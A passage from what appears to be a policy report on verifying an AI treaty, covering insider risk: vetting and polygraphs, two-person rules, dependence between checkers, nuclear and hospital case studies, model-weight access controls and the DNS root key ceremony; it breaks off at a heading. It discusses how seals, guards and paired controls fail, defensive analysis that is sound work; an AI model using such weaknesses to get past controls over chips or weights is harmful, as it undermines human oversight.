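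Contractors could keep similar records of their test set-ups. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator that finds a faulty configuration months later can tell a customer which of that customer's runs were affected. The column suggests recording the version, the configuration, who approved it and what changed. With such a record, each customer could have asked Irregular for a list of its affected runs instead of searching every transcript, although the record would not have closed the connection there.

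### Second suppliers and supervised repair

A second supplier helps most when it repeats the first one's work. If a developer instead splits its tests evenly between two contractors, a mistake by either still spoils half of the results. Cankaya applies this kind of duplication to network taps, which would ideally consist of several very simple devices from separate supply chains. The devices would all compute the same hashes, and a disagreement would show that at least one was faulty or compromised.

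No second supplier can sign firmware for a chip that accepts only NVIDIA's signature, so this remedy is easier to apply to monitoring equipment than to AI chips. Suppliers may also be less independent than they appear. PKfail affected competing computer makers because they had all used one company's test key, and rival AI chip designers often rely on the same manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Shared habits are harder to see than shared keys or manufacturers. In the same month that Irregular's accidental internet connection came to light, the UK's AI Security Institute had trouble in its own cyber tests. According to OpenAI, the institute had deliberately switched on internet access but had not told the models explicitly how they could use it. Moving tests from one evaluator to the other would therefore not have kept a developer's models off the internet.

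Vendor engineers would still enter the data centre to make repairs, under the continuous watch that Cankaya proposes for every visitor. The safest repair on site is to swap the faulty unit for a spare that the verifier has drawn at random from a sealed store, so that the engineer can't choose which device goes in. The old unit is then either shredded or diagnosed in a room where both sides can watch. If an engineer has to work on a running machine, the laptop and test equipment should belong to the site, stay there between visits and have no outside connection, and a recorder should save every command.

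Supervision of this kind makes it harder to install an unknown part or copy a key unnoticed, but it does much less to stop an engineer from typing a harmful command that looks routine. Syrian officials could have watched Frutiger throughout his visits to Damascus without being able to tell whether he was repairing their machines or weakening them. A recording at least lets a better-informed expert review the work later. The parties could also require the vendor to hand over its repair manuals and train technicians from both sides, though the trainees would learn only what the vendor chose to teach.

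## Can vetting find the disloyal custodian in time?

A regime that depends on a few signers, inspectors and engineers could vet them for loyalty, as governments already do with staff who handle nuclear weapons. Vetting helps, but it cannot be the main protection. Disloyal employees are so rare that most of the people an imperfect test flags will be loyal, and someone who was loyal when hired may later change sides or give in to a threat.

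### How the United States vets its nuclear staff

Since the early 1960s, the US military has run a Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) for people who work with nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022) covers bomber and missile crews, but also jobs much like those in AI verification. Staff who look after the weapons' keys and codes need certification, and so do people who work on "near-single-point-failure elements" of the nuclear command system. Inspectors with access to weapons need the same level of certification as the people they inspect.

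A candidate has to pass a background investigation and a drug test. Medical staff read the candidate's health records. A certifying official then reads the personnel file, interviews the candidate and decides whether to certify them. The official considers debts, drinking, crimes, security violations and anything a blackmailer could use. Some staff in nuclear command also face random polygraph ("lie detector") tests.

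Investigators repeat the background check every five years. Between checks, the certifying official watches how people behave and can see their medical, police and credit records. Certified staff must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. If a doubt arises, the official can suspend someone for three months at a time, up to a year. Permanent removal, or decertification, needs a second official's approval.

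Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, collected the yearly decertification figures. The programme decertified 5,128 of 119,625 people (4.3%) in 1975 and 1,900 of 66,510 (2.9%) in 1990. Abrams thinks drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy, both introduced in 1981, explain most of the decline. From 1975 to 1990, drug abuse accounted for 30% of about 66,000 removals and alcohol for 11%. The other categories were negligence, criminal or military convictions, mental or character traits, and poor attitude, with no category for espionage.

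The US Department of Energy ran a similar programme for its own nuclear staff. *Personnel Security Assurance Program* (Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education, 2001) found that from 1992 to 2000, generally fewer than 5% of each year's removals concerned loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most of the others had administrative causes, such as retirement or late paperwork.

These programmes remove many people whose difficulties are visible. The figures do not measure how many spies the programmes caught or missed. A disloyal custodian who stays sober, pays the bills and does good work shows a certifying official few warning signs.

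### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, works through an example with 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. It assumes a more accurate test than the research gives any reason to expect. The examiner can set the threshold to catch most of the spies or to spare most of the innocent:

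| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

On the sensitive setting, 1,606 people fail, and only one in 200 of them is a spy. The employer would have to investigate all of them or damage the careers of 1,598 loyal people. Doctors sometimes screen patients with a crude test because they can follow it with a better one, but the Council found no better test to follow a polygraph. On the lenient setting, the employer has only 41 people to investigate, but eight of the ten spies keep their jobs. Passing the lenient test is also almost no evidence of loyalty, because it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 0.1% to 0.08%.

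The same problem affects background checks, since many loyal people also have debts or relatives abroad.

Screening gives better results for a small group that a rival is actively trying to recruit. Suppose a verification body has 50 custodians and, as in the earlier illustration, there is a 1% chance that the prover has compromised any one of them. On the sensitive setting, about eight would fail, and each of those would have about a 5% chance of being compromised. A custodian who passed would have a 0.24% chance of being compromised. If a compromised custodian could defeat all three technical layers, a violation would get through about 0.34% of the time, compared with 1.1% without the test.

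The real gain is probably smaller. The 57 studies that the Council used to estimate accuracy all concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, where the examiner can ask about a known event. Screening questions are vaguer, such as whether someone has ever revealed a secret. An intelligence service could coach its recruit, and the Council found enough evidence to worry that people can learn to beat the test. The body would also have to suspend or investigate eight of its 50 specialists.

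The Council concluded that US agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen employees, and that a failed test should lead only to further investigation. The Energy Department later narrowed its testing from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

Vetting also relies on somebody acting on warnings. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan drew ten lessons for nuclear managers from failures in many kinds of organisation. Most of the lessons are assumptions that managers should give up, the first being that disloyalty happens only elsewhere. Others are that background checks can be trusted, that colleagues will recognise warning signs, and that conspiracies can be ruled out.

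In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. The political scientist Amy Zegart, who studied the case, described it in *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded panel discussion from the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation. Over six years Hasan had openly defended suicide bombers and told colleagues that religious law took precedence over the US Constitution. The instructor stopped one of his presentations because it caused such an uproar among his classmates. Several people reported him to superiors, and two called him a ticking time bomb.

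His superiors had reasons to leave him alone. He was about to move to Fort Hood, where other officers would be responsible for him, and the officer who arranged the transfer told a colleague there, "You're getting our worst." Removing an officer was also slow and laborious, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination.

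The transfer also destroyed evidence, because the Army kept detailed notes on officers only at their local base and threw them away when an officer moved. The forms that followed him to Fort Hood had yes-or-no boxes, and his were positive.

An FBI-led task force had meanwhile intercepted emails between Hasan and Anwar al-Awlaki, an al-Qaeda cleric. In the first, almost a year before the attack, Hasan asked whether a Muslim soldier who killed fellow soldiers would be a martyr. The official who investigated came from a unit that mostly handled fraud. He spent four hours searching databases, interviewed nobody, and decided that the emails were research, partly because Hasan had used his real name. Bunn and Sagan report that two offices of the task force each thought the other was monitoring later messages.

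An AI verification body could easily repeat these mistakes. A vendor might know that an engineer had quarrelled with his manager, a data centre operator might know that he had asked for unusual access, and a ministry might know that he had unexplained money. Each fact may look harmless unless somebody puts the three together.

Officials had a more general warning before the murder of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister. In June 1984 she sent the army against Sikh separatists who had occupied the Golden Temple in Amritsar, and death threats followed. Her security service brought in more guards, but the officer in charge later admitted that they had prepared for an attack from outside and had not imagined one from within the house. Other officials saw the danger and proposed posting Sikh bodyguards only on the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, because she could not claim to be secular if she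 removed people of one community from her own home. On 31 October she was killed by two Sikh guards, a longstanding favourite of hers and a man who had only recently joined.

Bunn and Sagan use the case to warn against trusting well-liked employees and against letting leaders overrule security staff for political reasons. But the proposed rule would have moved every Sikh bodyguard because of his religion, and the guide mentions no evidence that either killer had aroused personal suspicion. A treaty body that barred all engineers who came from a suspect country would face a similar objection, and would lose honest specialists it might not be able to replace.

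Even excellent vetting of both guards might have missed a change of loyalty during those few months. Coercion can work even faster. In 2004, thieves kidnapped the families of two managers at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland and forced the managers to help them steal £26 million. The managers, who may have been perfectly loyal to the bank, helped in order to protect their families.

Other protections therefore have to work when vetting fails, and managers often overrate those too. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of tamper-indicating seal in which testers defeated every type undetected, in about five minutes on average. They also cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Cankaya's design for AI data centres uses both seals and guards, so it would have to allow for undetected tampering and disloyal guards.

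### Why colleagues stay silent

Close colleagues are best placed to notice a change in a custodian, and under peer reporting they are asked to tell a superior. This differs from the whistleblowing layer, in which employees are asked to report violations to the verifier.

Peer reporting worked poorly in the nuclear programme. *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), quotes a senior defence official as saying that it was "rarely a factor" in alerting supervisors. The rules did not require it at the time. The report describes two Navy cases, which match deaths that Abrams places at the Bangor submarine base in Washington state. In 1989 a young Marine killed himself on guard duty. He had talked about suicide, but his comrades thought he was joking. A year later a submarine technician killed three people and then himself. Fellow sailors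 knew that he drank heavily and carried an unauthorised handgun, but nobody had told his superiors.

Staff may not report a colleague's worrying remarks even when they are required to. Between 2002 and 2008 Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear power plants, where he called non-Muslim colleagues infidels and warned them to "look out" if a holy war came. Workers had a duty to report such remarks, but apparently none of his fellow union members did. Authorities in Yemen later arrested him over alleged links to al-Qaeda.

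Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders, in which supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand in 97% of cases. That is a strong reason to listen to colleagues, but the study started with known saboteurs, so it does not show how many harmless employees behaved the same way. An organisation that acted on every such sign might have the same trouble as one that used the sensitive polygraph setting.

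A report would be hard to keep anonymous in a small group of key custodians. The person who made it might have to keep working beside the colleague they reported, or do that colleague's work during a suspension. If the group had no spare custodian, a report could stop the signing of urgent firmware repairs. Friends of the colleague would therefore have strong reasons to wait for better evidence before reporting.

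The draft rules that GAO reviewed introduced a duty to report concerns and added that failing to do so might cast doubt on a person's own reliability. This threat could backfire, because someone who ignored an early sign then has a reason to hide a later one. The programme's approach to removal is more helpful, because removal does not count as a punishment and people can ask to step aside temporarily when they are ill or under stress. A verification body could copy this approach, keep enough reserve custodians to make suspension easy, and take reports through an office outside the custodian's own team. It could also test whether people report problems by having a custodian break a minor rule in front of colleagues.

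### What vetting achieves

The best argument for vetting is that it can reduce disloyalty even if it never identifies a traitor. People who expect an investigation may not apply, or may decide that spying is too risky. The National Research Council accepts that polygraphs probably have some deterrent value, though this depends on what people believe about the machine. It found no evidence that a real polygraph leads to more confessions than an inactive machine that the subject believes is working.

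Robert Hanssen's case is mixed evidence for deterrence. A Justice Department report on Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, listed his confidence that he could "get away with it" among his motives. He avoided posts that required a polygraph, so the tests influenced him, but he still spied from posts without them. He also worked in counterintelligence and searched the FBI's own database for his name to find out whether he was under investigation. A verification body should therefore apply its checks to every sensitive post and watch the people who run the checks especially closely.

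Vetting also removes people whom a rival could recruit cheaply, such as an engineer with gambling debts. Many of these people would also make mistakes or miss work, so removing them reduces error and absence too. Ordinary good management also helps. In the sabotage study, 92% of the attacks followed a dismissal, demotion, dispute or similar event at work, and Bunn and Sagan note that fair complaint procedures and action against bullying bosses cost little.

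Finally, vetting makes it harder for a rival to recruit a custodian. The rival has to find someone without obvious weaknesses, hide the payments from financial checks and perhaps train the recruit to pass a polygraph. Nobody has measured how much this lowers the probability of compromise. Vetting would probably stop a criminal more often than a state.

Despite these benefits, the Council warns that screening can drive away people with scarce skills. It also warns that officials who trust screening too much may relax their other precautions, but a custodian who has passed every check still needs supervision.

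### Vetting for a treaty body

National vetting assumes that the government doing it can be trusted. The US manual lists "allegiance to the United States" among its requirements. It also makes a senior official responsible for ensuring that NATO partners whose personnel have access to US nuclear weapons run an equivalent programme. This can work between allies because they mostly fear the same adversaries.

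A body that verifies an AI agreement between rivals would also need national governments to vet their own citizens, since it would have no police force or right to search tax and medical records. But the home government may itself want to cheat. A Chinese or American custodian who would secretly obey Beijing or Washington could pass that government's checks with an excellent record. The checks might even favour such people. According to Abrams, the Soviet Union chose nuclear staff with "sound" political backgrounds and gave most of the sensitive posts to ethnic Russians. A foreign service would struggle to recruit a custodian chosen this way, but the home government could easily direct one.

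Letting the other side repeat the investigation would expose custodians to recruitment or blackmail by its intelligence service, because a vetting file records a person's debts, illnesses, family ties and secrets. Few governments would hand such files on their key custodians to a rival.

The body could still interview candidates itself, record what its staff do at work and require them to disclose their finances. These checks might uncover a bribe from the other side. They are much less likely to uncover an employee who takes no money, has broken no rule and is waiting for one instruction from home. The body should therefore assume that a single order could compromise all custodians from one country, however well each has done in vetting.

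## How much does a second person add?

Vetting will miss some disloyal custodians, so a verification regime can also forbid custodians to act alone. The two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action, and each must be able to recognise a wrong act. The second person adds more protection if they would notice what the first one did and would not fail for the same reasons.

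### What the nuclear rule requires

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets up "no-lone zones" around nuclear weapons, where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, trained in weapon safety and assigned to that task. Each must also be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* adds that each must be in a position to detect it. Under these rules, a guard who can't tell a harmful command from a routine one would not count as the second person.

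Having two people present does not always satisfy the rule. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team. The person who controls the entrance cannot count as the partner of somebody inside, and a full team must escort any unqualified visitor. A violation occurs as soon as somebody alone in the zone has an opportunity to tamper, even if they don't take it. Team members who see someone do something wrong must step in immediately and then report it.

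The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars people from the two-person team if they have access to a category of secrets that includes ways to bypass a weapon's protections. It also defines "prevent" as making an event less likely, not guaranteeing that it won't happen.

Firmware signing could easily comply with this rule without achieving its purpose, because two signers can both approve a file that neither understands. To recognise a wrong file, the second signer would need something to compare it with, such as the hash from an independent reproducible build. The ban on people with bypass knowledge would also exclude engineers who know a chip's unfixed flaws from signing, but they could review the code beforehand.

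### Server rooms and model weights

The US National Security Agency (NSA) adopted a two-person rule for computer administrators after one of its contractors, Edward Snowden, leaked secret documents in 2013. That June, its director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that about 1,000 administrators, most of them contractors, had similar access in parts of the network, according to The Washington Times (2013). Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* reported that he was considering requiring two people of comparable authority and experience. Comparable authority matters because a junior administrator may not challenge a senior one.

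By July the agency was locking the rooms that held its most sensitive data and requiring a team of two to enter, Alexander told a conference in Colorado. But it had some 15,000 sites to change, according to Schneier on Security's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*. The same post cites John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who sold encryption secrets to the Soviet Union. The Navy responded by requiring two people to handle its most sensitive keys.

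Three years later, two-person control of data centres was still only partly in place, according to the DoD Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The audit covered seven of the forty security measures that the NSA had begun after the leak. At three of the four sites they visited, auditors found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment. The agency had told Congress in 2015 that 34 of the forty measures were complete. When a heavily redacted version of the audit came out, FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the NSA had also failed to reduce the number of users with privileged access.

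A two-person door offers much less protection if the racks behind it are unlocked. Once both people are inside, one can open a cabinet in the next aisle while the other works. AI data centres have long rows of near-identical racks, so they could have the same gap.

AI developers use a similar control to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic presents this mainly as a way to stop an intruder who has taken over one employee's account.

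The control is weaker against the employees themselves. A colleague can judge a written justification without seeing what the employee does after getting access. Anthropic also puts state-compromised insiders and "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of the standard. It defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, which includes the people whose requests the second person approves. A verification regime could copy the procedure, but it would have to defend against both groups of insiders.

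### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

If two checkers each miss 1% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss about one error in 10,000. In practice, their misses are rarely independent. The checkers may have had the same training, read the same misleading document or become tired by the end of the same shift.

Swain and Guttmann proposed a correction for this in Sandia National Laboratories' 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. If a person working independently fails with probability k, the chance that they fail after somebody else has failed is a + (1 − a)k, where a is the degree of dependence between the two people. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when the second person always fails if the first does. The handbook defines three levels in between.

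| Dependence | a | Second checker misses what the first missed | Both miss it | Improvement over one checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 100 times |
| Low | 1/20 | 5.95% | 0.06% | 17 times |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 15.1% | 0.15% | 6.6 times |
| High | 1/2 | 50.5% | 0.505% | 2 times |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% | None |

Even low dependence removes most of the benefit of a second checker. However careful the checkers are, the second cannot reduce missed errors by more than a factor of 1/a, which is 20 at low dependence and 2 at high dependence. Adding checkers is a poor substitute for making them independent. If a third checker depends moderately on the first two, all three miss an error in about 0.023% of cases, more than twice as often as two independent checkers.

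*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the handbook gave no documented basis for the values it assigned to these levels and recommended revising them, yet engineers have used them unchanged for four decades. In 2021, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a newer model that accounts for how a first failure changes the conditions for later actions.

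Yang and Park tried to estimate the dependence using data from students running a simplified reactor simulator. For eight pairs of tasks, they got values from about 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's moderate level. These results only weakly support higher values, because each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials with one or two joint failures, and the examples include no pair without a joint failure. The tasks were also successive steps by an operator, whereas a two-person rule involves one person checking another.

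In one preliminary result, estimated dependence was 26 percentage points lower when the two tasks used different parts of the control screen. This may be a reason to give two firmware signers separate computers and displays, so that one tampered screen cannot mislead both.

A verification body could use the same method to measure dependence in its own pairs. Suppose it slipped 200 altered files into the work of two signers, each of whom normally misses 5% of such files. If the first signer missed ten and the second missed five of those ten, the estimated dependence would be (0.5 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 47%. With so few misses the estimate would be rough, but enough to show that the signers were far from independent.

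### Double-checking medicines

The largest body of evidence on paired checks comes from hospitals, where two nurses often check a dose before one of them gives it. In 2020 Koyama and colleagues reviewed thirteen studies of this practice. Only three were of good quality. One of those found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. Across the thirteen studies, that rate ranged from 52% to 97%. None measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

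A year later Westbrook and colleagues published a study that helps explain the disappointing results. Observers followed 298 nurses in an Australian children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A separate reviewer, who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose, compared the observations with the patients' records.

Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses fully double-checked almost all of these, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the answer, such as the dose she had calculated. The remaining 6.5% got an incomplete check or none. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check than without one, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

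The results were better when nurses chose to double-check. Double-checking was optional for 1,577 doses, and nurses did it for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416 doses, a statistically significant difference. Nurses who asked for a second check may have paid more attention to it, but they may also have been more careful in general. The study included too few independent checks to show how well they work.

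Signers at an AI verification body would be tempted to save time in the same way. If the first signer reads out a file's hash and the second confirms that it looks right, the second has not really checked anything. The second signer should get the expected hash from another source, compute the file's hash on another machine and write down the result before hearing the first signer's. In the hospital, each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes. Firmware releases are much rarer than doses of medicine, so a regime could spend longer checking each one.

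### When one of the two is disloyal

The handbook's formulas describe honest mistakes, so they apply to disloyalty only by analogy. Unlike a tired nurse who makes a mistake, a disloyal signer can pick the moment, prepare an explanation and look for a second recruit.

The analogy still helps to show why recognition matters so much. Suppose again that the prover has compromised each of two signers independently with probability 1%. If an honest second signer always recognises an altered file, it gets through only 0.01% of the time. If the honest signer recognises only half of the altered files, the figure is

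0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.00505

or about 0.5%. This is the same result as at high dependence, because the chance that an honest partner notices nothing has the same effect as a. If the second signer approves whatever arrives, the figure is 1% and the second signature has added nothing. A prover facing an inattentive pair needs to recruit only one of them.

Bribery experiments give some reason to worry that two people may also corrupt each other. In 2011 the economist Jan Schickora tested the two-person rule, which companies often call the four-eyes principle. In his laboratory game, a player could offer a bribe to an official, played either by one participant or by two who had to decide together. Accepting the bribe harmed others. The pairs behaved more corruptly than the individuals. Later bribery experiments have given conflicting results, so Schickora's finding can't be treated as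 a general rule.

In a 2015 experiment, Weisel and Shalvi had two people each roll a die in private and report the number, the second after hearing the first's report. The experimenters paid both only if the reports matched, and paid more for higher numbers. Honest players would match about 17% of the time, but these pairs reported a match in about 82% of rounds. They reported matches 48% more often than people who rolled twice and reported alone, and 96% more often than pairs in which lying benefited only the partner.

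In these games the second person gained from joining in and had no duty to stop the first, whereas a nuclear weapons technician has that duty and faces severe punishment for neglecting it. But the die game is still relevant to AI verification, where both members of a pair may gain from the same lapse. For example, two signers at one vendor may both want a release to go out on time, and two inspectors may both prefer a visit that turns up no problems. A pair is safer if one member's employer gains when that member finds a problem.

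The two-person rule also calls for spare people. If each of two signers is available 95% of the time, both are available only about 90% of the time. A pool of ten qualified signers solves this problem but increases the risk of collusion. If each signer has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two of the ten are compromised is about 0.43%, compared with 0.01% for a fixed pair. If signers can choose their partners, those two can arrange to work together. Drawing the pair at random for each release lowers the risk per release to 0.01%, although two compromised signers who wait may eventually be paired.

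### Can more guards make a site less safe?

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned against the rush to add guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. He gave three reasons why more guards might make a site less secure. Each new guard might be working for the attackers and could defeat the whole force from inside, which is a common-mode failure. Guards may also shirk when they expect others to do the job. Finally, people who feel safer may take bigger risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

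All three problems could occur in AI verification. A vendor that adds a second signer might relax its code reviews, and two inspectors might each assume that the other had checked the seals. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft that year. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, but none had caught switches that were apparently installed upside down. Norman offers no evidence that fewer reviewers would have caught them. A fourth problem, he adds, is that dedicated workers defeat controls that get in their way. They prop open locked doors, for example, because finishing the job feels more urgent than preventing an unlikely attack. A signer might similarly lend a colleague her access card so that an urgent repair can go out.

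Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another's performance, but replied that Sagan's conclusion depended on the curves he had assumed. To illustrate shirking, Sagan started with one guard who is 75% effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. With six guards, the effectiveness of each guard and of the whole force is zero. Bunn kept the rest of the example but multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added, so the force's effectiveness never reaches zero.

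The table shows Bunn's comparison for up to six guards, assuming the force succeeds if at least one guard does. In the last column, a lone guard is only 10% effective, but each additional guard makes every guard 20% more effective.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Start at 10%, multiply by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
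| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

Bunn found the subtractive version implausible because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently do not think six guards are useless. But he had no data to show which curve was right, and said nobody had published any. A second guard improves the result on all four curves, but the curves differ on the effect of the third and later guards.

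Larger forces can also make a site safer. Bunn cited guards at some US nuclear plants who felt so outgunned that they expected to run from an attack. With more colleagues, they might stand and fight. A traitor is a serious problem in a force of five guards facing three attackers, but much less of one in a force of twenty. A larger force also has enough people to assign guards in pairs wherever a lone insider could cause a catastrophe. According to Bunn, Russia went further and used a three-man rule for its nuclear weapons guards.

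Unlike twenty guards, who can overpower one traitor, twenty signers cannot undo a signature that one of them was able to make alone. The benefit of adding a person therefore comes from requiring a second approval for each act. A larger pool of signers is useful mainly because it lets the work continue when somebody is away.

Expanding too quickly would be a particular danger for a new verification agency. Bunn reported evidence that, after 2001, managers at US nuclear plants made existing guards work longer hours, rushed background checks and training, and held down pay. An AI treaty with a short deadline could lead an agency to do the same with its inspectors.

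In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. Infiltration made security worse as the guard force grew, and shirking added to the damage. Overcompensation alone did not reverse the gains from adding guards, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltration. These results also follow from assumptions, one of which is that managers keep hiring guards without expanding their capacity to supervise them. Bunn suggested collecting real data from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage. A verification agency could similarly vary the size of its inspection teams in exercises and compare how many hidden chips teams of each size find.

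### When everyone skips the same check

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, which was going to take them to Louisiana for disposal. Six of the missiles had nuclear warheads by mistake. The crew that took the missiles out of storage, the crew that towed them to the aircraft and the crew that loaded them had all failed to check properly what was in them. A member of the flight crew then inspected only the missiles on one wing, none of which had a nuclear warhead.

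The bomber stood on the runway apron overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, and flew to Louisiana the next day. Airmen there discovered the warheads that evening, after about 36 hours in which nobody had known they were missing.

If four crews each had an independent 1% chance of missing the warheads, all four would miss them once in 100 million transfers. But Air Force investigators found that crews had stopped strictly following the required procedures. Each crew could assume that the previous one had done its checks, and all of them had grown used to the same shortcuts. Having several people at each stage did little good when the whole team thought skipping a check was normal.

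Two US Air Force officers staff each underground missile launch centre, and neither can launch a missile alone. In January 2014, investigators looking into drug use discovered that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sending one another the answers to their monthly proficiency tests. By the end of the month the Air Force had suspended 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers, for cheating or for knowing about it and not reporting it. The pass mark was 90%, but many officers believed that their careers depended on perfect scores.

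All of these officers had passed the military's reliability checks, and working in pairs had not led anyone to report the cheating. With 92 of 190 officers involved, 23% of randomly drawn pairs would consist of two involved officers. The other pairs would not necessarily have exposed the cheating either, since an officer who didn't know about it couldn't report it. Still, cheating in a test is very different from sabotage, and nothing suggests that these officers would have launched a missile without orders.

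Two signers at the same chip vendor would share an employer, a training course and probably a manager, much as the officers at Malmstrom did. A second signer from another organisation would be less likely to share the first one's habits, but would need to know the firmware well enough to recognise a bad release.

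## What does a key ceremony protect against?

A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure for creating or using an important key. It brings people from outside the organisation into the signing room. The internet's address system provides a well-documented example.

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its root key lets software detect forged answers, because every signed answer can be traced back to that key through a chain of other keys.

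ICANN, a US nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through its affiliate PTI. The US company Verisign maintains the root zone, the list at the top of the internet's naming system, and signs it with its own keys. ICANN's key signs Verisign's public keys, usually four times a year. According to PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), nobody who helps control one organisation's key may help control the other's.

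### Ceremony 62, step by step

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) documents a signing on 12 August at El Segundo, California, one of two sites that hold the key. The other is in Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out who has to attend a signing and what each person controls:

| Role | What the person does or controls | Number needed to sign |
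|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Runs the script and holds one of the two metal keys to each deposit box | 1 |
| Internal witness | Confirms that the others follow the script | 2 |
| Equipment-safe controller | Knows the combination of the safe that holds the HSMs | 1 of 2 |
| Credentials-safe controller | Knows the combination of the safe that holds the deposit boxes | 1 of 2 |
| Crypto officer | Holds the other metal key to one deposit box | 3 of 7 |
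| System administrator | Fixes equipment that breaks down | 1 |
| Recovery share holder | Keeps a share of the key that decrypts the backups | None |

The crypto officers and recovery share holders are volunteers from the internet's technical community who do not work for ICANN, PTI or Verisign. Crypto officers enable everyday use of the root key, and each site has seven of its own. The seven recovery share holders serve both sites and are needed only if IANA has to restore the key from a backup, which takes five of them. They keep their shares in bank deposit boxes or somewhere similar. Five dishonest share holders would still need a copy of the encrypted backup, which IANA keeps in its equipment safe.

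Before the ceremony, IANA's staff write the script and publish a draft. Verisign sends them a request file containing its public keys for the next quarter. The staff compute the file's hash and confirm it with Verisign by another route, such as a telephone call.

The administrator and an internal witness must enter the ceremony room together, and nobody may stay there alone. The same rule applies to the safe room, a cage inside the ceremony room. The two controllers open their safes. Each crypto officer then opens a deposit box with the administrator and takes out a smart card in a tamper-evident bag. Nobody may open a box until three officers are present.

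CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes how staff start a laptop from a read-only disc and connect it to the HSM with one cable for data and another for the log. The officers' cards activate the HSM.

The laptop checks that whoever made the request holds the matching private keys and that the request follows on from Verisign's previous one. If it can't trace the request back to the previous one, staff need confirmation from a known source. For example, a Verisign employee whom the participants know can read out the hash over a loudspeaker. The HSM then signs a set of keys for each of nine ten-day periods. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so consecutive ones overlap.

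To close the ceremony, staff copy the signatures to portable media, switch off the HSM, seal everything in numbered bags and lock it away. At Ceremony 62 they also destroyed two old HSMs.

Anyone can watch a ceremony live, and a few observers can attend in person. Within six days of the November 2025 ceremony, IANA had published the draft script, the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the laptop's software and the logs of the laptop and the HSM, according to *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 59 Materials* (Foley, 2025).

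According to slides by Filip, a key ceremony in May 2022 involved 14 people and took six hours, though it also included replacing officers' cards. A vendor could manage that for a root key it uses a few times a year, but probably not for every urgent firmware repair.

### Closed borders and discontinued hardware

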